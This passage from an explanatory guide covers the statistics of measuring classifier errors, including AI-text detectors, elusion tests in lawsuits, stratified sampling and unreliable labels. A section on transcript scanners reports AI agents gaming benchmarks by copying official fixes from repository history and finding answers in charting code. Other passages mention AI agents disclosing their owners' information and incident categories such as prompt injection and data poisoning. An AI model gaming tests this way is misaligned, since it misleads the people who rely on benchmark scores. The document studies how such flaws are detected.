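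RoBERTa misses few AI-written texts at a threshold of 0.5 only because it flags nearly every text. OriginalityAI missed 37% of the texts by Claude Opus 4 at that threshold, but at most 4.4% of them in any genre with tuned thresholds.

Jabarian and Imas chose the tuned thresholds on the same texts they used for scoring, to show each detector at its best. A single threshold fitted to a few hundred texts can gain only a little from chance, so most of the improvement would probably carry over to new texts of the same genre. But OriginalityAI's best threshold was 0.003 for novels and 0.72 for résumés, so a customer who applies one threshold to everything will not get these results.

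The tuned thresholds maximise Youden's J, which gives both error rates equal weight. A university may consider a false accusation much worse than a miss, so Jabarian and Imas also propose a cap on the false positive rate. The university chooses the cap, sets each detector's threshold to stay within it, and compares how much AI-written text each detector misses. A cap of 0.5% would allow up to 50 false flags in 10,000 honestly written essays. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary from the University of Chicago, reports that Pangram still caught nearly all AI-written text under this cap, while the other detectors caught much less.

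Testers who create the positive cases themselves can be certain of the labels, but real users may produce different cases. Epoch AI had three newer models write passages from a short prompt, and the commercial detectors missed at most 1% of them. When the models instead imitated a particular author's style from five sample passages, the detectors missed between 10% and 18%.

A detector's miss rate also depends on which model wrote the texts, so it means little unless the testers state the models and prompts they used. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, had 23 model versions rewrite scientific abstracts. The detector Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed most of the rewrites by one recent model, Muse-Glimmer.

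An organisation can often use dates to label its own human-written texts, but dates can't prove that a text was written by AI. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied applications to an American master's programme. Among applicants from before ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged 0.8% and Pangram 0.3%, counting only the detectors' firmest verdicts. The researchers could not estimate how many AI users the detectors missed, because nobody knows which later applicants used AI. GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants in 2025, which the researchers consider more likely an undercount than an overcount.

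In their data, the measured error rate also depends heavily on what counts as a case and what counts as a flag. Each year, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays but 0.5% to 1.4% of applicants, because each applicant submitted at least five essays and one flagged essay was enough to flag the applicant. Pangram flagged 0.2% of applicants from 2020 when only its "AI" verdict counted as a flag, and 6.3% when "mixed" counted too.

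### False positives among non-native English writers

In the best-known measurement of AI-text detectors, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-written. All but two of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one detector.

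Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. Many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of AI, but people with a small vocabulary also write predictable text. The share of TOEFL essays flagged fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched their wording, and the share of American essays flagged rose to 57% after it simplified theirs. These results support the explanation, although a strict definition would no longer count either set as human because ChatGPT had edited both.

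Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 openly available detectors on about 105,000 documents that non-native writers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the detectors. Park and colleagues rescaled all the scores and applied a threshold of 0.5 to every detector, so some of the extreme rates may come from the threshold.

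There were also no native writers for comparison, so even a very high rate of flagged documents is hard to interpret. RoBERTa flagged 93% of these documents, but this is not evidence of bias against non-native writers, because a detector of the same kind flagged 95% of the general English texts collected by Jabarian and Imas. A rate near zero does not prove that a detector is good either. Binoculars flagged almost none of the documents, but it missed more than two-thirds of every model's rewrites in the tests by Nakajima and Mizuno.

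At least one commercial detector, GPTZero, looks better. Isley and colleagues found no evidence that it wrongly flagged international applicants, or applicants who had taken an English test, more often than others. Applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many TOEFL candidates, so the result may not hold for weaker writers. Text length may also matter. Turnitin, which sells a detector, reported a significant gap for non-native writers only in texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026).

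The 61% figure may therefore be a poor guide to the detectors that universities buy today, but it is still a good reason to test those detectors separately on the writers whose work they will check. *How Short Is Too Short?* also recommends this.

### How many cases are enough

Liang and colleagues could show the gap with fewer than 200 essays because it was so large. Smaller differences need more cases. Suppose the classifier's true sensitivity is s and the answer set contains n positives. The share that the classifier catches will vary by chance around s, with a standard deviation of √(s(1 − s)/n). The Wilson interval contains every value of s for which the observed share p lies within z standard deviations, where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Solving for s gives its two ends:

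[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

If the classifier catches 80 of 100 positives, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity is (0.819 ± 0.081) / 1.038, or 71% to 87%. If it catches 16 of 20, the observed share is still 80%, but the interval widens to (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 58% to 92%.

For sensitivity, n is the number of positives in the set, and a random sample of the company's conversations contains very few. The table shows what the company could expect from samples of different sizes.

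| Conversations labelled | Harmful | Caught | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 49–94% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many labels. A sample of 1,000 could also easily contain 5 or 15 harmful conversations instead of 10. The same sample measures specificity well, because it contains about 990 harmless conversations. If the classifier passes 970 of them, its specificity lies between 96.9% and 98.7%. The next section describes ways to find enough harmful conversations with less labelling.

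Even a test with no errors leaves the true error rate uncertain. If a detector flags none of n human texts, the upper end of the Wilson interval for its false positive rate is z²/(n + z²). Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages, so their false positive rates on such texts could be as high as 0.8%. The uncertainty is somewhat greater than this because the passages came from only 99 authors, and passages by the same author are likely to resemble each other.

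By the same formula, the number of human texts limits how strict a cap the testers can check. Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, and Pangram still missed only about 1% of the texts by most models. But a detector can meet that cap on 1,992 human texts only by flagging none of them, and its true false positive rate could still be 0.19%, or 19 times the cap. Confirming a rate below 0.01% would take more than 38,000 human texts with none flagged, compared with about 770 for the 0.5% cap.

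These intervals cover only chance variation in which cases were sampled. They do not account for errors from a vague definition, borrowed cases or wrong labels, and adding more cases of the same kind will not fix these problems.

### Error rates by group and category

An overall rate can hide a group for which the classifier barely works. Suppose the company's classifier catches 80 of the 100 harmful conversations in its answer set: 78 of the 90 in English and 2 of the 10 in Portuguese. Its sensitivity is 87% in English and 20% in Portuguese. The intervals (78–92% and 6–51%) do not overlap, so ten Portuguese conversations are enough to reveal the problem, but they are too few to measure it well. To measure sensitivity in Portuguese as precisely as in English, the company would need about 90 harmful Portuguese conversations.

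The overall rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. In Epoch AI's style-imitation test, Pangram missed 1% of the fiction, 4% of the blog posts and 25% of the scientific writing, for an average of 10%. A journal that screens scientific papers should expect a miss rate closer to 25%. OriginalityAI wrongly flagged 19 of the 495 human passages, and 16 of those 19 were fiction.

The differences can be even greater with many categories. Lambros and Wilson checked whether an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications matched the public record of incidents. They used three language models to sort 6,639 incident reports into 20 risk categories or mark them as out of scope, then estimated each category's precision from 323 hand-checked classifications and an answer set of 1,200 incidents.

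Precision was 93% for prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions to a model, and 13% for weaknesses in vector databases and embeddings (the numerical form in which many AI systems store text). About seven in eight incidents put in the second category belonged elsewhere, often under data poisoning. The average precision across all categories would have been misleading for both.

Some of the low figures arise because the category definitions overlap. A deepfake video that spreads political disinformation fits three of the 20 categories, and people also had trouble choosing between them. A rule about which category takes priority would settle such cases, whereas a better classifier would not.

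Other figures are based on very few checked cases. For one category, a kind of attack through fine-tuning, only one case was checked, and it turned out to be wrong. The precision is still listed as 33% because Lambros and Wilson start from the assumption that every precision between 0% and 100% is equally likely. Under the same assumption, the estimate would have been 67% if the case had been right. Their 90% interval for this category runs from 3% to 78%.

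Most of the reports came from databases of software vulnerabilities and read like engineering notes, but 342 came from a collection of AI-related harms and read like news stories. All 323 classifications checked by hand for precision came from the vulnerability databases. For the news-style reports, Lambros and Wilson therefore had to rely on their starting assumption, which is centred on a precision of 50%.

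This affected the largest disagreement they found, which was over misinformation. It ranked second by incidents and thirteenth among the experts. Its high incident rank rests on the news-style reports, so Lambros and Wilson warn that better measurement is more likely to change this category's rank than any other's. Checking even 30 cases from those reports would have determined their overall precision to within about 17 percentage points.

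## Finding the missed cases when they are rare

The company can find its false positives by reading the 2,780 flagged conversations. Its 200 misses are among the 97,220 unflagged conversations, about one in 486. The most direct way to look for them is to label a random sample of the unflagged conversations. A sample of 500 contains about one miss on average, and about 36% of samples that size contain none.

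### The rule of three

Suppose the company labels 500 unflagged conversations and finds nothing harmful. There may still be misses among the rest, but the sample limits how many. If a share q of the unflagged conversations is harmful, each draw is harmless with probability 1 − q, and n draws are all harmless with probability (1 − q)^n. The highest plausible q is the one that would give a clean sample only 5% of the time:

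(1 − q)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = −3.0. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, so

q ≈ 3 / n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 500 clean conversations, up to 0.6% of the unflagged ones could be harmful, or about 580 misses. The classifier caught 800 harmful conversations, so its sensitivity could be as low as 800 / 1,380, or 58%. (The Wilson interval puts the limit slightly higher, at 0.76%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.)

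In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, many of whom were then reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations. Drug regulators use it for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can give a side effect a higher official frequency than it really has. The rule gives an upper limit, so the company should not report 580 misses as its estimate.

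The limit also assumes that the reviewers recognise every harmful conversation they read. If they recognise only a share r, the limit rises to 3 / (n × r). If r is 71%, as it was for the unaided mammogram readers, finding no harmful conversations in a sample of 500 is compatible with about 820 misses and a sensitivity of 49%.

Finding one miss also leaves the sensitivity very uncertain. One miss in 500 gives an estimate of 194 misses in all and a sensitivity of 80%, which happens to be correct. But the same result is compatible with about 920 misses and a sensitivity of 46%.

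Small samples are much better at revealing that a classifier misses many harmful conversations. In World B the classifier missed 3,170, so a random sample of 500 unflagged conversations would contain about 16 of them. The chance of drawing none is about one in 16 million. An afternoon or two of reading would therefore distinguish the two worlds, which the company's own counts cannot do. Measuring sensitivity precisely in World A takes far more work, because the company would have to read almost 49,000 unflagged conversations to find 100 misses.

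### Elusion tests in lawsuits

American lawyers have checked unflagged cases this way for years. Each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents, and uses search terms or a trained classifier to find them among thousands or millions of files. Lawyers call the unflagged files the null set, and the elusion rate is the share of them that are relevant. To estimate that rate, they read a random sample of the null set, which is called an elusion test.

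*Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2018) approved such a test in a dispute over the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder. The manufacturer, Mallinckrodt, objected that the test would be expensive but gave no evidence of the cost. The plaintiffs had proposed a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence, which requires reading about 2,400 documents when the null set is large.

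A later patent case shows how the result can be misread. Deal Genius had searched its emails for documents relevant to its dispute with a competitor, O2COOL, leaving a null set of 590,706 documents. It read a random 2,397 of them and found two relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%. The court had appointed a lawyer, Philip Favro, to settle disputes about the search. In *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, Favro calculated that about 530 relevant documents remained in the null set, which had by then grown to 662,502.

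O2COOL then asked for a search that included the names of two people. The search returned 28 documents, all relevant, and none had been in the sample. A random sample of 2,397 documents would contain none of those 28 about 89% of the time, so their absence doesn't indicate that anything was wrong with the sample, although Favro took it as a reason to doubt the elusion test.

Favro's other objection is stronger. A poor search can still have a low elusion rate, because the rate doesn't measure how many relevant documents the search found. That round of searches had produced only 54 documents. If about 530 relevant documents remained, it had found roughly one in eleven. The estimate of 530 is very uncertain, because two relevant documents in the sample are compatible with anything from about 100 to 1,700 in the null set. But even if only 100 remained, the search had missed most of the relevant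 documents. Favro ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents that a broader search had turned up.

The chat company could make the same mistake. In World B, the classifier's elusion rate is only 3.3%, although it misses almost two-thirds of the harmful conversations.

Some researchers confuse the elusion rate with the false negative rate. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), a language model looked for posts in which AI agents disclosed information about their owners. People read 361 of the 34,987 posts it had not flagged and found six disclosures. The study calls the resulting 1.7% a false negative rate, which would normally mean that the model caught 98.3% of all disclosures. The figure is an elusion rate, the share of unflagged posts that are disclosures, and it implies roughly 580 missed disclosures. The wrong name does not affect the study's later calculations, which use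 the figure correctly.

### Weighting an uneven sample

To estimate sensitivity, the company needs labels for both flagged and unflagged conversations, and it can label the two groups at different rates. Statisticians call this stratified sampling and the groups strata. The company then weights each labelled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a conversation with a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 conversations.

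The weighted count is right on average. A conversation that the company has probability p of drawing adds 1/p to the count if drawn and 0 otherwise, so on average it adds p × 1/p = 1.

This is also how to repair verification bias. When the reviewers checked every flagged conversation but only a random 972 of the unflagged ones, the checked conversations alone gave a sensitivity of 99.8%. With weights, the figures are:

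| | Checked | Weight | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| False positives | 1,980 | 1 | 1,980 |
| Misses | 2 | 100 | 200 |
| True negatives | 970 | 100 | 97,000 |

Sensitivity is now 800 / 1,000, or 80%, and specificity is 97,000 / 98,980, or 98%. Both are correct.

However, the company was lucky to find exactly two misses. The next table shows how often a random 972 would give each result.

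| Misses found | Estimated misses | Estimated sensitivity | Chance of this result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 14% |
| 1 | 100 | 89% | 27% |
| 2 | 200 | 80% | 27% |
| 3 | 300 | 73% | 18% |
| 4 or more | 400 or more | 67% or less | 14% |

Weighting removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on a few misses. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows this with a hypothetical cancer screening of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 patients with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 50 / 55, or 91%. Weighting scales the 50 cancers up to 67 and the 5 up to 50, so the corrected sensitivity is 67 / 117, or 57%. If the doctors had found two missed cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%, and with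 one it would be 87%.

The same article re-examines published studies. One study of a test based on the virus that causes cervical cancer found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single miss would have lowered that figure to 70%. A study of heart scans found 32 misses, and its corrected sensitivity of 65% was much more stable. It would have been 68% with 25 misses and 62% with 40.

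The correction also assumes that only the flag affected which cases people checked. If doctors biopsied the patients with normal scans who looked ill, those 40 would include more cancers than a random 40, and multiplying by ten would overestimate the misses. The company avoids this problem by drawing its 972 conversations at random.

### Dividing up the unflagged cases

The company can find more misses for the same work by also dividing the unflagged conversations into strata. Kumar and Raj explain in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* that if a classifier were always right in one group and always wrong in another, one label from each group would be enough to work out its accuracy. Real groups are never that uniform, but dividing cases by the classifier's score makes them more so. In some of their tests, stratifying cut the number of labels needed for a given precision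 by as much as 60%.

When misses are rare, labelling extra high-scoring conversations finds many more misses but makes the estimate of their total only somewhat more precise. Suppose the 7,220 unflagged conversations with the highest scores contain 150 of the 200 misses, and the other 90,000 contain 50. If the company labels 500 conversations from each group, it finds about 11 misses, compared with 2 in a random 1,000. But the standard deviation of its estimate falls only from 139 misses to 105, because each labelled conversation from the larger group represents 180, and finding one more or one fewer miss there changes the estimate by 180.

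The most precise estimate comes from dividing the labels in proportion to N × √(q(1 − q)), where N is the size of a group and q is the share of it that is harmful. Here that means about 330 labels from the high-scoring group and 670 from the rest, which gives a standard deviation of 100. The company should therefore mostly read the conversations that look least suspicious. It would first need a small pilot sample to estimate the shares.

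Farahat had the same difficulty with job postings. In the tenth of postings where remote work was most common, employers said 26% of the unflagged ones were remote. In the tenth where it was rarest, 1.2% were, so reading 100 unflagged postings there would turn up about one miss. Even so, most of the uncertainty in the audit came from the largest group of unflagged postings, where one posting read could represent 300.

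Pinterest uses unequal sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. A post's chance of selection is proportional to

views × (risk score + ε),

where the risk score comes from the company's safety models and ε is a small constant. Popular and suspicious posts are more likely to enter the sample, and the weights then undo the imbalance. The constant guarantees that every post with at least one view has some chance of selection, because no weight can make up for a case that had none. The risk scores affect only who gets into the sample. If they become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but does not become biased.

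Anyone who reports results from such a sample has to apply the weights. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) searched for mistakes in machine translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, and deliberately sampled many passages that a risk score had marked as doubtful. A panel of language models found major errors in 6.9% of the sample, but the weighted estimate for the whole collection was 2.9%.

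### Measuring scanners for agent transcripts

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) used a stratified sample to measure how many benchmark flaws LLM judges miss. Agentic benchmarks set tasks for AI agents, such as repairing a program, and keep a transcript of everything the agent does. Some flaws are visible only in these transcripts, which can be far too long for people to read in bulk.

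The study looked for four kinds of flaw in tasks: the agent can find the answer without doing the task, the agent can guess the answer, a tool the agent needs is broken, or the task doesn't specify the answer's format, so correct answers fail. Each flaw had its own "scanner", a language model prompted to look for it. Every scanner ran on both GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scanners graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of the flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affects whether the agent passes), and a grade of 2 or 3 counted as a flag.

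The researchers developed the prompts on one set of transcripts and tested them on another. Five people graded 770 development transcripts without seeing any scanner's output. These transcripts contained few clear flaws, so the researchers added some artificial ones for prompt development. They then froze the scanners and ran them on held-out tasks, including some from benchmarks not used in development.

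They also calculated in advance how many transcripts they would need. Ruling out a flaw rate above 5% takes about 60 clean transcripts if the grader never misses a flaw, 75 if it catches 80%, and 120 if it catches half, as the rule of three predicts. Measuring a scanner's sensitivity takes much more work. With 100 verified flaws, a sensitivity of 85% has a margin of error of about 8.5 percentage points. If one transcript in ten has the flaw, finding 100 means reading about 1,000 transcripts for each kind of flaw.

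To reduce the reading, the researchers aimed to draw 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark and weighted the results. People reviewed 742 test transcripts in all. Even with so many flagged transcripts in the sample, none of the four flaws came near the target of 100. The table gives the weighted sensitivities with their 95% intervals. In the last column, a transcript counts as flagged if either model flagged it.

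| Flaw | Verified cases | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Either model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 62 | 70% (58–84%) | 42% (33–53%) | 75% (63–88%) |
| Unclear answer format | 20 | 25% (13–51%) | 45% (27–70%) | 61% (40–89%) |
| Answer easy to guess | 19 | 93% (80–100%) | 44% (29–64%) | 93% (79–100%) |
| Broken tool | 10 | 74% (42–100%) | 17% (0–46%) | 78% (45–100%) |

Sensitivity ranges from 17% to 93%, so whether LLM judges can find benchmark flaws depends on the model and the flaw. Some of the intervals are too wide to be very useful. For example, GPT-5.4's sensitivity to broken tools is estimated from ten verified cases, so it might catch fewer than half of the broken tools or all of them.

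In one row, weighting lowers GPT-5.4's estimated sensitivity from 70% to 25%. The model flagged 14 of the 20 verified cases of an unclear answer format, but the six it missed came from large groups of unflagged transcripts that the reviewers had sampled thinly. For the weighted figure to be 25%, each missed case must represent about seven times as many transcripts as each case it caught, so the estimate depends heavily on those six cases.

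The reviewers of the test set could see the scanners' outputs, unlike the people who graded the development set. Automation bias could therefore have led them to overlook flaws the scanners had missed, which would make the sensitivities too high. The results give no clear sign of this. For answers available to the agent, GPT-5.4's sensitivity rose from 53% on the development set to 70% on the test set, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's fell from 47% to 42%, and it also fell for the other three flaws. The two sets contain different tasks, and the researchers had tuned the prompts on the first, so the comparison cannot rule out the bias. Having a few people grade some of the test transcripts blind would have been a better check. Mohl and colleagues warn that their graders may have missed flaws, since long transcripts full of code are hard to read.

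The scanners nevertheless found real problems. In SWE-Bench-Verified, a widely used test of bug fixing, they found agents looking up the official repair in the project's history and copying it. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research, they found some answers in the code that draws the charts. Many other flags were wrong, with precision between 12% and 69%, so people had to check them. One scanner flagged ordinary customer-service conversations as leaks because a simulated user and an agent were exchanging information, as the task required.

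### Searching where misses are likely

Reviewers who want examples of misses, perhaps to improve the classifier, can find them faster by searching where misses are likely. Each such search favours some misses over others, so its results need careful interpretation.

One approach is to run a second classifier and read the cases on which the two disagree. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compares a conventional machine-learning system with a language model on 3,753 payments, of which 1,251 were illicit. Both caught 652 of the illicit payments. The language model alone caught 410, the conventional system alone caught 59, and both missed 130. Reading the disagreements would reveal 410 of the conventional system's 540 misses, but only 59 of the language model's 189, because both systems missed the other 130.

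The transcript scanners had the same weakness. Of 32 development transcripts in which people found that the answer was available to the agent, GPT-5.4 missed 15 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 17. Both models missed 12 of the same transcripts, compared with about 8 expected if their errors were independent.

An analyst can avoid this blind spot by also sampling the cases on which the classifiers agree. Ye, Hazra and colleagues did this in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) to check DeepSeek, a language model that was marking answers to financial questions. A second model, Claude, marked 3,000 of the same answers and disagreed with DeepSeek on 252. One of the researchers then labelled those 252 answers and another 252 on which the models agreed, without seeing either model's verdict. After weighting, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. These figures imply that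 both models were wrong on about 5% of the answers, so reviewing only the disagreements would have missed more than half of DeepSeek's errors.

Another approach is to read the unflagged cases whose scores fall just below the threshold. These usually contain more misses than the rest, but they exclude the misses that the classifier confidently scored as negative. In the payments data, the conventional system flagged scores above 0.80. The language model caught 410 illicit payments that this system missed. Those payments made up almost all of a group with an average score of 0.13, so reading the cases near 0.80 would have turned up few of them.

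The Pali translations show that many major errors can lie outside the highest-risk group. Among the 500 passages with the highest risk scores, 28% had major errors, compared with 1.8% in the lowest-scoring fifth. But if the four lower-risk groups each make up a fifth of the collection, as their names suggest, an editor who corrected only the highest-risk group would leave about 60% of the major errors in place.

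People can also search for misses using a method independent of the classifier, as O2COOL did with its list of names. That search found 28 relevant documents with 100% precision, whereas random sampling had taken 2,397 readings to find two. This proves that the first search missed at least 28 relevant documents, but not how many it missed in total.

Two searches can yield an estimate of the total if their misses are independent, a method that ecologists use to count animals. The number of positives that both miss should then be

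(found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both.

For the illicit payments this gives 59 × 410 / 652, or about 37, but the true number is 130. The estimate is too low because some payments were hard for both systems to catch. It would be too high if each system tended to catch what the other missed.

Finally, testers can create positive cases themselves, as they do for AI-text detectors, and see how many the classifier catches. These synthetic positives are easy to find, but they may be easier or harder to classify than real ones. Mohl and colleagues altered some benchmark tasks so that the agent had the full solution in front of it. Many agents ignored the solution and did the work honestly, and some of them failed. Their transcripts showed little sign that the task was flawed, so a scanner that did not flag them had hardly made a mistake. When the researchers told agents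 to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners flagged almost every transcript, but agents in real use seldom do this. The researchers used these cases only to develop the scanners and left them out of the reported sensitivities.

The company could use synthetic positives in a similar way. If its staff write 50 harmful conversations in Portuguese and the classifier flags only 10, they have found a serious weakness without reading any unflagged conversations. They still would not know the classifier's sensitivity on real conversations in Portuguese.

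## When the answer set itself is wrong

The labels in an answer set can be wrong too. If a labeller marks a harmless conversation as harmful and the company's classifier correctly leaves it unflagged, the results will count the classifier's decision as a miss.

Wrong labels have three main causes. Labellers make careless mistakes, for example when they skim a long conversation. Definitions can be unclear, and then competent people label the same case differently, as doctors do when they disagree about what counts as sepsis. Labellers who see the classifier's output may also copy it, as may graders who can see what a transcript scanner flagged.

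Relabelling some cases helps to tell these causes apart. A slip usually disappears when somebody rereads the case, whereas a disagreement over the definition remains after both labellers have explained their reasons. Copying is harder to notice, because people who saw the same output tend to agree with each other. In the experiment in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, each final label was the majority vote of five people who had all seen the language model's suggestions, so the vote did not remove the influence of those suggestions. People who saw suggestions also felt more confident in their answers.

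Unclear definitions may be the most common of the three in tests of AI behaviour. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) audits the benchmarks used to test Jev, a detector of AI failures. Among the 21 benchmarks whose items the auditors read one by one, problems of interpretation were the most common verdict on 9, and errors by Jev on only 4.

### How label errors distort the measured rates

Suppose a labeller reads all 100,000 conversations and recognises every harmful one, but wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, regardless of whether the classifier flagged them. That adds 990 mislabelled conversations to the 1,000 that are really harmful. The classifier flags 800 of the 1,000 and, because it flags 2% of harmless conversations, about 20 of the 990. Its measured sensitivity is therefore 820 out of 1,990, or 41%, instead of 80%.

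Suppose instead that seeing the classifier's output influences the labeller, who overlooks half of the 200 misses and wrongly confirms a tenth of the 1,980 false positives. Measured sensitivity rises to 91%.

| | Correct labels | 1% of harmless conversations mislabelled | Labels that share the classifier's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 1,000 | 1,990 | 1,098 |
| Of those, flagged | 800 | 820 | 998 |
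| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 41% | 91% |
| Measured specificity | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Measured precision | 29% | 29% | 36% |

When the label errors are independent of the classifier's, the distortion follows a simple formula. If w is the share of positive labels that are correct, then

measured sensitivity = w × sensitivity + (1 − w) × false positive rate.

In the example, w is about one half because the labeller mislabels 1% of the harmless conversations, which is nearly as many conversations as there are harmful ones. The measured sensitivity would stay above 75% only if the labeller mislabelled no more than about one in 1,450 harmless conversations. If half the conversations in the answer set were harmful, the same 1% error rate would lower the measured sensitivity by less than one percentage point.

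The formula also implies that the measured sensitivity stays correct when a labeller misses harmful conversations at random, because the remaining positive labels are all correct and the classifier catches 80% of them. For example, blood culture, the usual reference standard for typhoid tests, detects only about half of cases but gives almost no false positives. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) gives a hypothetical example in which a fifth of patients have typhoid and a new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the new test's errors are independent of blood culture's, comparing the two gives the correct sensitivity of 80%, but the measured specificity falls to 82%.

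A reference test that looks better can do more harm. If the reference's sensitivity and specificity are both 85%, the new test's measured sensitivity is 51% when the two tests' errors are independent and 83% when they overlap as much as those figures allow.

Statisticians can correct for label errors that are independent of the classifier's errors if they know how frequent the label errors are. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes a correction for unreliable expert readings, which otherwise make sensitivity and specificity look too low. But every correction method simulated in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the reference and the test tended to be wrong about the same patients. An analyst who doesn't know whether the errors overlap cannot tell whether the measured sensitivity is too high or too low.

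### What agreement between labellers measures

Since the company has no perfect labels to check against, it compares its labellers with each other. The simplest statistic is percentage agreement, the share of cases that two people label the same way. Cohen's kappa corrects this for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two labellers each recognise 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly mark 1% of harmless ones as harmful, and their errors are independent. They agree on 97.86% of the company's conversations, but they would agree on 96.29% by chance alone. Kappa is therefore (97.86 − 96.29) / (100 − 96.29), or 0.42. The next table compares this with the kappa for the same two labellers on a set that is half harmful.

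| Share of conversations that are harmful | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of one labeller's positives that the other also marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.9% | 0.42 | 43% |
| 50% | 90.0% | 0.80 | 89% |

The labellers are equally skilled in both rows, but percentage agreement is higher in the first and kappa is much higher in the second. Readers can learn little about label quality from either figure unless they also know how common positives were.

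The last column is more useful when positives are rare. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting agreement separately for positive and negative cases, and discourages relying on overall agreement or kappa alone. In one example, a new test and an older one agreed on 552 of 572 patients (96.5%), but the new test was positive for only 40 of the 59 patients who tested positive on the older one.

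Two labellers can also agree and both be wrong. In another of the FDA's examples, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong about 7 of those 211.

### Language models as labellers

Language models label far more cheaply than people, so developers increasingly use them to check the labels in benchmarks. In *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, Tang and Qu (2026) tested how well this works on BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar. Each item is a pair of sentences, with a label marking which one is acceptable. About 20 people had judged each of 348 pairs. For 19 of these pairs, at most half of the people agreed with the label.

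Three language models chose the same sentence as the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, compared with 93.4% for panels of five people. But the models rejected only 9% to 20% of the 19 labels that people had rejected, or about two to four labels, while a single person rejected 47%.

People supported 329 of the 348 labels, so a checker that approved every label without reading it would have agreed with them on about 94.5% of the pairs. High agreement with people is therefore almost no evidence that the models can find bad labels.

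These detection rates are imprecise because they are based on only 19 faulty pairs, and a rejected label may reflect dialect rather than a mistake. The models did better on a Quebec French benchmark with 112 faulty pairs, catching 38% to 46% of them, compared with 50% for one person. When Tang and Qu had the models rate each sentence separately, the models caught more faulty pairs in both languages but also rejected many good ones.

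The wrongly rejected pairs tended to be harder. Ten other language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the good pairs that one checking model rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting every rejected pair would make the benchmark easier for the models it is meant to test. Tang and Qu recommend sending such pairs to people instead.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, a study of Pali translations, found the opposite pattern, with lower agreement but few missed errors. Its author, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 translations and found errors in 190. A panel of three language models flagged 185 of those (97%), but it also flagged 102 translations that the author considered valid, for a precision of 64.5%. The panel and the author gave the same verdict (valid, minor error or major error) on only 72% of translations, with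 a kappa of 0.56, which is much lower agreement than in the grammar study.

The 97% is probably too high for the collection as a whole, again because of verification bias. The author deliberately included many translations that the panel had already flagged, so these made up 57% of the 500 but an estimated 12% of the whole collection. Weighting the flagged and unflagged groups by their true sizes lowers the panel's estimated sensitivity to roughly 79%. This figure is still imprecise because the author also favoured difficult cases within each group.

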